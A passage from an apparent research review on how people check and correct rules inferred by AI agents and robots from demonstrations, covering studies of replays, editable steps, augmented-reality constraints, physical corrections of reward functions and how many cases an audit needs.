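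The replay revealed some conditions that players had not mentioned. To lure a defender away, one player moved to the side of the field while staying near a teammate who had the ball. The player mentioned only the move to the side, and the program ignored the distance to the teammate. The rule "move to the side" looks right in a diagram, but a replay makes the mistake obvious if the virtual player runs to a spot far from the teammate. If the virtual player happens to choose a good spot, the replay doesn't show the mistake.

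The narration can mislead. The model writes each spoken line when it writes the program, and the line about a clear lane plays whenever the program's test for a clear lane succeeds. If the test is wrong, the explanation is wrong too, though a viewer can catch the error by seeing a defender in the lane.

Completeness was the share of boxes and arrows in the participant's own diagram that also appeared in the program's diagram. It averaged about 77% at first and rose by an average of 16.7% after feedback, based on only 12 people. A one-sided test for improvement gave p = 0.03. A two-sided test would give about 0.06, so the evidence is fairly weak. Participants drew their own diagrams after seeing both versions of the program's diagram, which may have influenced what they drew. Correctness, which participants scored from the replays, started at about 70% and rose less.

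The ratings were much more favourable. Of the 20 participants, 18 found it easy to correct the system, and all 20 found the replays easy to follow. But seven participants saw no improvement in either completeness or correctness, so at least five found correction easy without improving their program. They were probably rating how easy it was to give feedback, which they could judge directly, rather than how much the feedback achieved. Participants' average rating of whether the program was accurate enough to teach someone else rose from 3.5 out of 7 before feedback to 4.6 after.

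Four of the seven had programs that got stuck. They could see the virtual player standing still, but neither the replay nor the diagram showed which condition it was waiting for. Two failures involved requests for curved runs, which clearer feedback could not have fixed because the system could not represent them.

Replays also cover little of a complicated program. A program with four independent yes-or-no conditions has 16 possible combinations of them, and participants usually watched three replays. The diagram shows all the branches at once, but five of the 20 participants found it hard to interpret as it grew.

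### Editable steps for data tables

The experiment with *Dango*, the data-cleaning assistant, compares explanations more directly, because participants could run their programs and inspect the resulting tables whether they got an uneditable summary, editable steps, or editable steps with clarifying questions.

The steps come from fixed templates, one for each command in the program. A command to delete a table always becomes "Delete the table", followed by the table's name and any condition. Because the language model doesn't write these steps, it cannot leave one out or invent one, as it can in the summary. Most participants (82%) agreed that the steps helped them understand the program, and 47% said the same of the summary. When participants had both steps and questions, 95% agreed that the steps helped.

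The editable steps also made repairs faster. Participants who got a wrong program on their first attempt took an average of 4 minutes and 6 seconds to fix it with the summary, and 2 minutes and 41 seconds with the steps. Adding clarifying questions reduced the repair time only slightly further, to 2 minutes and 25 seconds, so the time the questions saved on whole tasks probably came mainly from preventing wrong programs.

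It is less clear whether editing the steps led to the faster repairs. Participants could also ask for a change in the chat window. With the version that had steps but no questions, 66% considered this an effective way to fix errors, compared with 61% for editing a step. *Dango* reports no significant difference between the two ratings. Some of the benefit may have come from reading the steps, finding the faulty one, then describing it in the chat.

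### What each format lets users see and change

These systems give users different kinds of access to the same inferred rule.

| Format | What the user sees | What the user can change | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain-language rule | The general intention | Any of the wording | How the model will interpret a phrase |
| When-then rule | Each condition and change | One condition, change or example | What a label covers |
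| List of steps | The order and details of the actions | One step | How the steps will affect other data |
| Diagram | All the branches | A box or arrow, through a comment | Details behind a short label |
| Narrated replay | Behaviour in one situation | The behaviour at a marked moment or place | Branches that the replay does not reach |

Suppose an agent wrongly files an 85-dollar taxi ride without approval. A replay shows that the agent left the approval box unticked, but not why. A written summary such as "File small taxi rides without approval" suggests a possible cause, but the user can only guess whether the agent misread "small" or ignored it. A when-then rule with the condition "amount below 100" shows the faulty number and lets the user change it to 50.

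The more structured formats limit what users can express. The rules in ValiAssist's first prototype could not replace one piece of text with another, because its designers had not included that action. Instructors who used plain language wrote rules for ten kinds of purpose, while those who used when-then rules wrote them for eight. Even with the improved version, five of the 16 instructors preferred to create rules in plain language. Demonstration seems most useful to people who recognise a bad draft but have not yet worked out a general rule.

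Plain language can also produce better results than a simple rule format. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024), 37 non-programmers built filters for unwanted YouTube comments. Each participant first labelled 100 comments, which the researchers used to score that person's filters. Participants then spent up to 15 minutes with each of three tools. One took labelled examples, one took written rules, and one took instructions to a language model.

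The instructions generally produced the best filters. These filters caught more of the unwanted comments, while the share of removed comments that were unwanted was similar for all three tools. But performance often stopped improving within the first five minutes. Participants who wanted to refine their instructions began adding misclassified comments as examples or writing sentences that resembled rules. Rules gave participants more control and made it clearer why the filter had removed a comment, but handled context poorly.

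This does not contradict the ValiAssist results, because ValiAssist uses a different kind of rule. It puts plain-language labels inside a structured rule, so a language model can handle the context while the user adjusts one condition at a time. This combines some of the flexibility of instructions with some of the control of rules, but the label becomes the part that can go wrong.

### Rule format or visible cases

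Users might repair a when-then rule more successfully because its parts are easier to identify or because the tool shows where the rule matched. The experiments often change both at once, which makes it hard to tell which one helped.

| Experiment | What differed between versions | What all versions had |
|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | Formula, English text or decision tree | A map, but no way to run or edit the rule |
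| ValiAssist, first prototype | When-then rule or plain language | Rules inferred from edits and applied to other drafts |
| ValiAssist, later version | Rule format, learning from edits, links to evidence, examples and conflict warnings | Rules applied to other drafts, with relevant text highlighted |
| Chen and colleagues | Reading only, or editing with or without help | A decision tree and the model's decisions |
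| *Dango* | Summary or editable steps, with or without questions | A way to run the program and inspect the tables |

The study of the first ValiAssist prototype comes closest to isolating the effect of rule format. Its 12 users could create rules from edits in both formats and apply them to other drafts. On average, 72% of a person's plain-language rules had a distinct purpose, compared with 91% of their when-then rules. The rest were repeated attempts at the same thing, usually because an earlier rule had not worked. One person wrote nine plain-language rules with only three distinct purposes, repeatedly trying to make the feedback shorter. But the format made no significant difference to how many drafts people approved or how they rated the tools. The study did not measure repairs of seeded faults, so it does not show how much of the later gap between 77% and 32% comes from the format.

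Visible cases were not enough to help baseline users in the later study. They too could run their rules on other drafts and see highlighted passages, but they did so less often and seldom changed a rule afterwards. Several said that when a plain-language rule failed, they could not tell which part had caused the failure. The football players had a similar problem when the virtual player stood still. A visible case can show the user that something is wrong, and a structured rule can help the user find the part to change, so the two may be more useful together.

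None of these experiments used a four-group design, which could measure the two effects separately. Two groups would get a when-then rule containing a deliberate error, and the other two would get a plain-language rule containing one. For each type of rule, only one group would see how the rule treats other cases. Comparing the four groups would show whether seeing those cases helps more when the rule has separate parts.

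If a tool shows only the drafts that a rule matched, the user can spot unwanted matches but not the drafts that the rule missed. In the technical test of ValiAssist, missed drafts made up slightly more than half of the errors. ValiAssist shows the status of unmatched drafts, but an instructor has to open them to see whether the rule should have applied. In the receipts example, a list of everything the agent filed under Travel would include the 85-dollar ride, but not the airport shuttle that the agent left in the inbox.

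## Experiments on checking and correcting robots

A robot may store what it learned from a demonstration as a path, a set of constraints or a reward function, and the user has to judge this inferred rule in physical space. *Robot Programming with Augmented Reality* (2026) describes how users need to connect joint rotations, planned paths and coordinate frames (the reference points from which a robot measures positions) with movements in the room, which conventional interfaces leave them to do in their heads. Trying out a rule is also riskier with a robot than with software, because some physical mistakes, such as spilling a cup of coffee, can't be undone.

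Choosing the wrong coordinate frame is a common cause of wrong generalisations. Suppose a user guides a robot's arm to pick up a plate and put it down 30 cm to the right. The robot could store the destination as a fixed spot on the table or as "30 cm to the right of where the plate was". Both rules reproduce the demonstration. But if the user meant the fixed spot and the next plate starts 10 cm further left, the second rule puts it down 10 cm too far left.

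### Drawings of a demonstrated action

*Robot Programming by Demonstration with Interactive Action Visualizations* (Alexandrova, Cakmak and colleagues, 2014) describes an interface that shows users which object the robot measures each saved position from. The user demonstrates a task once on the PR2, a two-armed robot, by moving its arms and saving gripper positions. The robot measures each position from the nearest object, or from its own base if no object is close. A screen then shows a 3D drawing with an orange gripper for each saved position, a green box around each detected object, and a yellow arrow from each gripper to the object its position is measured from. The user can move or delete a gripper, or choose a different object to measure its position from.

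Ten people from a university community, aged 19 to 26, each programmed three tasks. They worked on each task until they were satisfied, then ran the program for the experimenter. All 30 programs succeeded. One of the researchers later ran each program with the objects in five new arrangements.

| Task | Average successes out of five | Programs that worked all five times | Successes with an expert's program |
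|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up a sponge and place it | 4.0 | 7 of 10 | 4 |
| Pick up a plate using both arms | 2.8 | 2 of 10 | 5 |
| Drop blocks into a box | 3.9 | 4 of 10 | 4 |

Only 13 of the 30 programs worked in every new arrangement. Some failures came from the robot's vision, which also caused the expert's failures. But the most common cause of poor results was a gripper position that depended on the wrong object. In two participants' plate programs, the plate's destination depended on its starting position. The arrow in the drawing showed this mistake, and the participants could have fixed it with a menu, but they had tried only one arrangement, in which the plate landed in the right place.

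The researchers had not told participants that the programs needed to work in new arrangements, and people who know this might check more carefully. Every participant had the drawing, so the study could not measure how much it helped. Participants reported using the drawing more than any of the editing features. Alexandrova and colleagues suggest that it helped people understand how the robot stored positions and therefore give better demonstrations. For example, someone who wanted a fixed destination could move the gripper well away from every object before saving the position.

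Forbes, Chung and colleagues (2014), in *Robot Programming by Demonstration with Crowdsourced Action Fixes*, describe a robot that starts from one demonstration, searches for scenes in which the action will not work, and asks other people to repair the action on a similar drawing. They tried this with 31 local crowd workers. The user doesn't have to imagine new scenes, but a crowd worker may not know what the user wanted. The robot may also count a plate that lands safely in the wrong place as a success.

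### Constraints drawn over the workspace

Users still have to match a drawing on a separate screen to the real table. *ARC-LfD* (Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, 2021) instead used augmented reality, with a headset that adds virtual objects to the wearer's view of the room. The user demonstrates a skill several times, and the software groups the recorded positions into a sequence of stages, each with a range of suitable gripper positions. For each stage, the headset shows a virtual gripper at one position from the range, so the user sees a trail of grippers along the robot's route.

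The user can then add constraints to any stage. A flat plane marks a height the gripper must stay above or below, a cone shows how far it may tilt, and a cylinder marks an area it must stay over. A gripper turns red if it violates a constraint. The software then discards positions that break the new constraints, relearns the ranges and shows a new trail for the user to check.

In one test, the user demonstrated moving an object across an empty table, and the researchers then stacked foam blocks halfway across. The user added a plane above the blocks, and the robot lifted the object over them without another demonstration. Similar edits let the robot put an object into a crate that had been turned on its side and pour into a bowl in a new place. Checking and updating each skill took about 120 seconds on average.

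In all three tests, the user was a member of the research team, who knew which constraint to add. The tests therefore show that the robot can use such constraints, but not that other people would notice when one is missing. The red warning covers only constraints that the user has already applied, so it does not help them notice a missing one. If nobody has added a height limit, a gripper on course to hit the blocks keeps its normal colour.

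The user may still spot a collision before it happens. Luebbers and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Rosen and others, in which augmented-reality drawings of a robot arm's path helped people spot collisions faster and more accurately. However, each path that ARC-LfD draws is only a sample. When the robot runs, it may pick other positions from the same ranges, and a separate planner computes the motion between them.

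*Robot Programming with Augmented Reality* describes a more controlled comparison between people who program a robot with augmented reality and people who program without it. It also examines whether the results depend on spatial ability. But it measures how usable people find the interface and how much mental effort it takes, so it cannot show whether augmented reality helps them predict the robot's movements more accurately.

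### Examples that reveal a robot's objective

A reward function is harder to draw because it has no location in the room. A self-driving car's reward function, for example, might weigh distance from other cars against speed. On an empty road, a cautious car and an aggressive one drive the same way, so a passenger can't tell which one they are in. But if another car is in the lane they need to join, the cautious car may slow down and merge behind it, while the aggressive one may cut in front.

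In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) had a simulated car pick situations that reveal its reward function. The software keeps an estimate of what the viewer believes that function to be, and repeatedly adds the situation that should most increase the viewer's belief in the correct one.

This requires a model of how people learn from examples. People can't see tiny differences in the car's path, which a perfect reasoner could use to rule out every other reward function from a single example. Huang and colleagues therefore tried several models of a less exact viewer. In the most successful model, the viewer rules out a reward function only if it would have produced a visibly different path.

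The researchers tested the examples on 242 people who passed an attention check. After watching the car, each person predicted which of four paths it would take in six new traffic situations and rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. They gained that number of points if they were correct and lost it if they were wrong.

The examples chosen for a less exact viewer led to significantly better scores than the single example chosen for a perfect one (p = 0.025), but not significantly better scores than eight randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23). The number of examples barely correlated with people's scores, but their variety mattered. People who had seen the car merge in front of another car, but never behind one, tended to expect it to always merge in front. They did worse on such cases than people who had seen no merging.

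When Huang and colleagues then made sure that the examples included each of the car's strategies, the chosen examples did beat the random ones, but only narrowly (p = 0.049, uncorrected for multiple comparisons). One-sided examples could also mislead users of office agents. A preview with ten small taxi receipts, all filed without approval, could make a user more confident about the 85-dollar ride for no good reason.

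The software can also adapt the examples to each viewer. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) tested people between demonstrations and used their answers to estimate what they believed about the robot. They then chose the next demonstrations to address gaps in each person's understanding. This reduced the regret in people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is how much less reward an answer earns than the robot's best behaviour, so a near miss counts for less than a serious mistake.

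Testing people on a robot's behaviour may also help them learn it. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) describes a study in which three groups learn how robots behave in two settings, including how strongly a robot avoids mud. One group predicts the robot's behaviour in new environments, and the others get tests based on self-explanation or erroneous examples. The study compares how well the groups can then predict what the robot will do.

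These experiments are stronger evidence about understanding than a usability rating, but they don't test whether people can find and correct errors in what a robot has inferred from their own demonstrations. Huang and colleagues chose the car's reward function themselves. Participants had to work out what it rewarded and had no way to correct it.

### How a push changes the reward function

A person standing next to a robot arm can correct it by pushing it. An ordinary robot may give way to the push and then return to its planned path, so the person has to keep pushing. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong reward function.

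When the robot feels a push, it estimates the path that the person wants. It does this by bending its planned path in the direction of the push and spreading the change smoothly over the neighbouring points. It then compares the two paths in terms of features, which are measurable properties such as height above the table. Each feature has a weight in the reward function, and the robot updates the weights like this:

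new weights = old weights + α · (features of the bent path − features of the planned path)

The number α controls how much the robot learns from each push. The rule follows from a version of the probability model for reward inference, in which people tend to choose pushes that lead to high-scoring paths. After updating the weights, the robot plans a new path for the rest of the task.

For example, a robot is carrying a mug past a laptop. It scores paths on two features, average height above the table and average distance from the laptop, both in units of 10 cm. The weight for height starts at 0 and the weight for distance at 1, so only staying farther from the laptop raises a path's score. The robot chooses a path with a height of 7 and a distance of 5. The user thinks this is too high and pushes the arm straight down, which lowers the path to a height of 5 and leaves the distance at 5.

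The height feature has changed by −2 and the distance feature by 0. With α = 0.5, the weight for height becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−2) = −1, and the weight for distance remains 1. The robot now loses a point for every 10 cm of height.

Pushes are rarely this precise. If the user's hand also drifts towards the laptop, the bent path might have a height of 5 and a distance of 4. The features have changed by −2 and −1, so the weights become −1 and 0.5. The table shows how the robot would score three possible paths in each case.

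| Path | Height | Distance from laptop | Score before the push | Score after a straight push | Score after a drifting push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7 | 5 | **5** | −2 | −4.5 |
| Low | 3 | 4 | 4 | **1** | −1 |
| Low and close to the laptop | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **−0.5** |

After the straight push, the robot switches to the low path, which is lower than the user pushed it, because it has learned to prefer low paths rather than a particular height. After the drifting push, the robot carries the mug within 10 cm of the laptop. The user never asked for this, and the push itself moved the arm only slightly closer to the laptop.

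Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, call this unintended learning. To prevent it, their robot updates only the weight for the feature the person most likely meant to change. In the example, height changed more than distance, so the robot would update only the weight for height and choose the same path as after the straight push. But someone who wants to change both features may need to push more than once. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) points out that intricate tasks often need several connected pushes, and that a robot loses information if it interprets each one separately.

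### What people noticed when the robot learned

Bajcsy and colleagues tested their method with ten people with technical backgrounds. The robot carried a cup but tilted it, lifted it too high or moved it over a laptop. Participants pushed the robot to correct each problem, both when it learned from the pushes and when it returned to its original path. When the robot learned, they used significantly less force and spent less time pushing, and its paths were closer to the target.

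Participants also noticed that the robot had learned. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of the task at 5.1, compared with 1.7 for the other robot. But they did not find its response to their corrections easier to anticipate, rating the learning robot 4.7 and the other 4.9, a difference that was not significant. One participant thought that a hard enough push sometimes put the robot into another mode.

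With only ten people, the study could have missed a modest difference in predictability. It also relied on ratings and did not test whether participants could predict the robot's path in a new situation. This is worth testing because a learned reward function affects more than the current movement. Losey and colleagues note that a robot that learns to stay closer to one table will also move closer to a second. This helps if the user generally prefers low paths, but it is a wrong generalisation if the first table was a special case.

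### Pushes the robot cannot interpret

Updating one feature at a time does not help if the robot has no feature for what the user wants. For example, a robot might represent a cup's height but not its angle. If the user twists the gripper to hold the cup upright and happens to lower the arm, the robot will interpret this as a request to move closer to the table. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) shows a robot that makes this mistake and moves up and down erratically as it learns from further pushes.

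Their method looks for wasted effort. If the user wanted to lower the arm, the easiest way would be to push it straight down. A push that goes mostly sideways, and lowers the arm only a little, probably had another purpose. The robot works out the gentlest push that would have changed its known features by the same amount, then calculates how well those features explain the real push:

β = k / (2λ · (‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

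Here ‖u‖ is the strength of the real push, and ‖u\*‖ is the strength of the gentlest one. The number of independent directions in which the user can push is k, and λ reflects how much people mind the effort. A high β means the push was an efficient way to change something the robot knows about.

Suppose k = 2, λ = 1 and height is the only known feature. A push of 3 downwards and 1 sideways has a squared strength of 9 + 1 = 10. The gentlest push with the same effect on height is 3 straight down, which has a squared strength of 9. The difference is 1, so β = 2 / (2 × 1) = 1. If the user instead pushes 1 downwards and 3 sideways, the squared strength is still 10, but the gentlest alternative has a squared strength of 1. The difference is then 9, so β = 2 / (2 × 9) ≈ 0.11.

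The researchers recorded pushes from 12 people who were told what to correct, to find out which values of β are suspiciously low. The robot uses these recordings to estimate the probability that one of its features explains a new push, and multiplies the update by that probability. If the probability is 10%, a push that would normally change a weight by 1 changes it by 0.1.

In the main experiment, 12 participants corrected the height or the angle of a cup. For each correction, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in another. Participants used both the new method and an ordinary one that learned fully from every push. When the robot lacked the feature, its movements had significantly smaller errors with the new method. When it had the feature, the methods did not differ significantly, so the new method did not noticeably slow useful learning.

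Participants also reported significantly less unintended learning with the new method, but their ratings of how well the robot completed and understood the task did not differ significantly. This makes sense because the method only stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson. To teach it the right one, the user still has to hold the cup upright or find another way to explain the problem.

Wasted effort is also an unreliable sign when two features are correlated. In a separate test, 12 people guided the arm by hand while keeping a cup of coffee away from their bodies. The robot had a feature for distance from a laptop but none for distance from a person. From one starting position, some people's paths also kept well away from the laptop, and the robot became confident that these people were protecting the laptop. Others guided the arm without regard to the laptop, and the robot correctly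 concluded that it could not explain their paths.

Similarly, an office agent that cannot represent amounts of money might infer that the user corrected the 85-dollar receipt because of the day it arrived.

### Explaining the missing feature in words

Words are a good way to convey which features matter, and some recent robots let the user name them. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which uses a language model to change a robot's list of features. If the user says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX can add a feature for distance from the laptop, broaden it to cover all electronic devices, and remove a feature about a bowl that no longer seems relevant. The robot then learns from demonstrations how much weight to give each feature relative to the others.

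Adding features alone is often not enough. In simulated tests, the researchers scored the robot's behaviour from 0 (the worst possible) to 1 (the best). A method that could only add features scored 1.00 when a missing feature was the only problem, but 0.59 when the robot needed to broaden a feature it already had. FLEX consistently scored higher than the other methods across the experiments, including a study in which 12 people each tried the methods being compared and corrected a robot in their own words.

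Broadening a feature, for example from laptops to all electronics, also gives the user a new inference to check. Someone who wants to protect an open laptop may not mind coffee passing near a calculator. In FLEX's basic procedure, the user watches the robot's next path and corrects it again if necessary. Unless another electronic device is on the table, the user can't tell from that path that the feature now covers all electronics.

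Participants in the FLEX study saw the desired path in advance, as did those in the pushing experiments by Bajcsy and colleagues and Bobu and colleagues. This gave every participant the same goal and made the results easy to score, but it also meant that participants checked the robot only by comparing its movement with a known answer. At home, the user would have to decide whether an unfamiliar movement was acceptable, perhaps without having thought about it before.

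### Asking about a neglected feature

Users may not realise that their demonstrations have left something out. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations. Suppose a user always keeps a cup within two degrees of upright but carries it past a laptop at distances of 20, 45 and 70 cm. The user probably kept the cup level on purpose. The distance may not matter to them, or they may have been too busy keeping the cup level to think about it.

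The robot compares the variation in each feature with simulations in which a robot either took that feature into account or ignored it. It then tells the user, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations. A language model helps pick out the features likely to matter, so the robot doesn't ask about every irrelevant detail.

In a user study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after this explanation than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance. The explanation names the feature to think about, while a replay can contain the mistake without drawing the user's attention to it. The study measured how much the robot could learn from the new demonstrations, but not whether users could predict what the robot would do next.

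Low variation can be misleading too. If the laptop was at the far edge of the table in every demonstration, its distance from the cup might hardly change, whatever the user wanted. The robot could assume the user kept that distance steady on purpose and ask about something else.

### Sketched paths and revised plans

Newer robots often run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *MolmoAct* (2025) describes one that users can steer by drawing a line on the camera image to show where the gripper should go. At each step, the model receives a new image with the line on it and produces the next movement. A line can be more precise than an instruction such as "go around the left side", although the line alone does not show how far from the camera the gripper should be.

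The drawn line guides only the current run, so a user who draws a detour around a laptop today may have to draw another tomorrow.

Other robots let users revise a plan in words. In *A Human-in-the-loop Approach to Robot Action Replanning through LLM Common-Sense Reasoning* (2025), ten people started with a plan for cleaning the top part of a tray in a Z-shaped motion and had to ask a language model to extend it to the whole tray. Four of them had never programmed a robot. After each change, they rated how well the new plan matched their request, and at the end they filled in a usability questionnaire.

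This study had no comparison group and recorded users' impressions rather than their predictions. The experimenter reviewed all the requests and resulting plans to find out why users were dissatisfied. Researchers would also need to count the cases in which a user was satisfied with a plan that did not do what they had asked to learn whether users catch wrong plans.

*Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) draws on a much larger data set of 3,585 physical corrections by 120 people. Participants could step in at any time, and the researchers use the timing of a correction as further evidence of the person's goal. They told participants that the robot was learning from them and that successful trials would earn a bonus, but the robot followed a predetermined path and everyone received the full bonus. The data therefore show when people correct a movement they can see, but not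 whether they would notice that a robot had learned the wrong thing from their correction.

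## Experiments on checking more complex behaviour

People can correct a robot's movement or a misfiled receipt when they see it, but they won't see most of what a complicated agent will do when they check it. An agent that handles a whole expenses process may apply dozens of conditions, some of which matter only a few times a year. A user who looks at ten receipts will probably not see any of those rare cases.

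Few experiments vary complexity directly. In most that do, participants judged rules that researchers had written, so the findings apply to demonstrations only by analogy.

### How many cases a user has to check

Suppose a rule gets a share p of cases wrong, and the user checks n cases at random. The chance that at least one of them exposes the fault is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the rule errs on 5% of cases, ten checks catch it about 40% of the time.

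| Share of cases the rule gets wrong | Chance that ten checks catch it | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 2,995 |

For small error rates, the last column is roughly 3 divided by the error rate. The formula holds only if the user recognises every error they look at. If they notice only half, they need 119 checks instead of 59 for a rule that errs on 5% of cases.

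The more conditions a rule has, the less often an agent that hasn't learned it makes an error. Suppose an employer requires approval only for rides that cost more than 50 dollars, were paid for in a foreign currency and were taken for a client. If one receipt in ten meets the first condition, one in five the second and one in four the third, and the conditions are independent, one receipt in 200 meets all three. An agent that never learned this rule is right 99.5% of the time, and the user has to check 598 random receipts for a 95% chance of seeing an error.

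Longer sequences make errors more common but harder to locate. If each of 20 steps independently goes wrong in 1% of runs, 18% of runs contain at least one error. A user who watches a few runs may well see one that went wrong, but then has to search 20 steps for the cause.

Rules that work individually can also conflict. For example, a client's taxi ride fits both "File taxi rides under Travel" and "File client expenses under Billing". Ten rules form 45 pairs that could conflict in this way, and 30 rules form 435. A user who tests each rule only on a typical case will miss these conflicts.

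### Choosing cases on which rules disagree

An agent that still has several candidate rules can ask about cases where they disagree, which can take far fewer checks than choosing cases at random. Suppose the rules "every taxi receipt" and "taxi receipts under 50 dollars" differ on 1% of a user's receipts. The user would need 299 random checks for a 95% chance of seeing one of those receipts. The agent can instead compare the two rules, find an 85-dollar ride and ask about it, and one correct answer decides between them.

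*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies this idea to temporal logic, a formal language for rules about what must hold over time, such as "deliver every object you pick up". Users label example runs as acceptable or unacceptable and, when they can, answer questions in ordinary words, so they don't need to know the language. Each label can rule out many candidate formulas, so the method can start with millions. A simulated teacher provides the labels in the worked example of a delivery robot, so the example does not show how accurately people would label such runs.

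Like other clarifying questions, comparing candidate rules cannot reveal a mistake that all the candidates share, or an error in carrying out the right rule. A random check could reveal either. The cases on which the candidates disagree are also often borderline, so the user may find them hard to judge.

Random checks also let users estimate how often the rule errs on receipts they haven't checked. If a user checks 59 random receipts and all are right, they can be 95% confident that the rule errs on less than 5% of similar receipts, provided they would have noticed an error. Checking 59 receipts that the agent selected doesn't support this estimate, because those receipts are not typical. A careful user could answer the agent's questions first, then check a random sample.

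### Judging longer specifications

The capture-the-flag experiment by Siu and colleagues also varied the complexity of the robot rules, which contained 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting. Neither measure significantly predicted whether people judged a rule correctly, although errors rose slightly with both. The researchers think stronger influences may have hidden the effect. People judged 45% of the rules correctly, which left limited room for longer rules to increase errors.

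One stronger influence was that participants tended to approve rules whether or not they were valid. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for a single winning plan and stopped when they found one. Someone checking a filing rule might similarly approve it after seeing one receipt in the right folder.

Familiarity with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems, correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28). Thirteen of the 62 participants were familiar with these methods. The experts were also very confident, and just as confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods mostly write and analyse rules rather than look for ways to break them, so experience in auditing or quality assurance might be more useful.

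The researchers also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students and researchers judged whether one sequence of events satisfied a rule. Those participants did better, perhaps because judging one sequence is easier than judging every sequence a rule permits. They had also studied this kind of logic and chose between two answers instead of three. They were still better at recognising sequences that satisfied the rule than sequences that violated it.

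In a 2024 follow-up led by Isabelle Hurley, Siu and colleagues tested whether people judge rules better if they have to work through examples. The game was simpler, with one robot that had to reach a target within 30 steps and keep away from opponents that never moved, but the rules were longer, at 43 to 97 symbols. Two groups had to draw routes on the map before answering. They needed three routes that obeyed a rule and won before they could call it valid, or one that obeyed it and lost before they could call it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked whether each route obeyed the rule. A third group answered without drawing.

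| Group | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% |
| Routes required, no feedback | 66% |
| Routes required, with feedback | 67% |

The differences were not significant. The comparison covers 45 of the 55 people who completed the experiment, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The scoring also disadvantaged the group with feedback, because participants who gave up after three failed routes received no credit for a correct guess.

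Drawing routes might not help much because three routes are a small sample of what a rule allows, and the participant picks them. A losing route proves that the rule is invalid, but someone who has not thought of it will draw three winning routes and approve the rule.

All three groups did better than the 50% expected from guessing. The game and the number of possible answers both differed from those in the 2023 experiment, so this result doesn't show that people find longer rules easier than the shorter ones tested then.

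### Which kinds of complexity slow readers

A rule can be complicated because it is long, repeats itself or uses unfamiliar concepts. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested these sources of complexity separately in six online experiments. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the results of the 367 who met their criteria, mainly by passing practice questions. Participants read lists of rules that recommended meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on what they already knew. The researchers wrote the lists by hand to resemble the output of machine-learning systems.

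The table gives the approximate extra time that people took to reach a correct answer.

| What the researchers varied | Range | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Lines in the list | 2 to 10 | 1 second per line |
| Terms in each outcome | 2 or 5 | 2 seconds per term |
| Newly defined concepts | 1 to 5 | 6 seconds per concept |
| Appearances of each condition | 2 to 5 | No significant effect |

New concepts slowed people most. Their effect was statistically significant in both settings, and the effects of lines and terms were significant in only one of the two. People also took about 8 seconds longer for meals and 13 seconds longer for medicines when a concept had its own name and definition than when the list spelled out its conditions each time. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make a list harder to scan. An agent that defines "small client trip" once and uses the phrase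 in five rules produces a shorter text, but the text may take longer to check.

None of these kinds of complexity significantly affected accuracy. Participants were told to put accuracy before speed, so they probably took longer when the task was harder. A busy user who spends the same few seconds on every rule might make more mistakes instead.

The type of question did affect accuracy. For some questions, participants predicted what the system would recommend. For others, the "what if" questions, they judged whether a recommendation would still be right if one condition changed. In the experiments on length, the odds of answering a "what if" question correctly were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds of correctly predicting a recommendation. This matters because an audit consists largely of "what if" questions. For example, a user who has seen what happens to a 40-dollar ride needs to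 know what would happen if it cost 85 dollars.

### Summaries of a reward function

Learned reward functions also become harder to check as they grow, because each extra feature adds a weight that the user has to understand. Sanneman and Shah's *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared ways of explaining reward functions with different numbers of features. More features increased people's mental workload and worsened their understanding. Giving people direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity, but full or nearly full information also increased their workload. Abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding better than the remaining methods and reduced workload when the reward function was complex.

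*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) brings together several such experiments. Some also varied how many tasks people did at once and how many robots shared the work. The experiments show a similar trade-off between complete information and workload. The best way to group features also depends on the setting and the user.

*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) reports a further experiment on what makes one grouping better than another. Participants saw a grid of 25 squares, each with a hidden reward between −1 and 1, and a coloured map that merged the squares into one to eight regions. The paper measures each map's complexity and distortion. Complexity is how much information the regions preserve about the individual squares, in bits. Two regions of equal size give 1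 bit, and eight of equal size give 3. Distortion is the average squared error of the best possible predictions of each square's reward from its region.

For example, four squares might have rewards of 1, 0.8, −0.8 and −1. A map could put the two high rewards in one region and the two low ones in the other. The best predictions are then 0.9 and −0.9, each prediction is off by 0.1, and the distortion is 0.01. Another map could pair 1 with −1 and 0.8 with −0.8. The best prediction for every square is then 0, and the distortion is 0.82. Both maps have a complexity of 1 bit, but the second is useless for telling good squares from bad ones.

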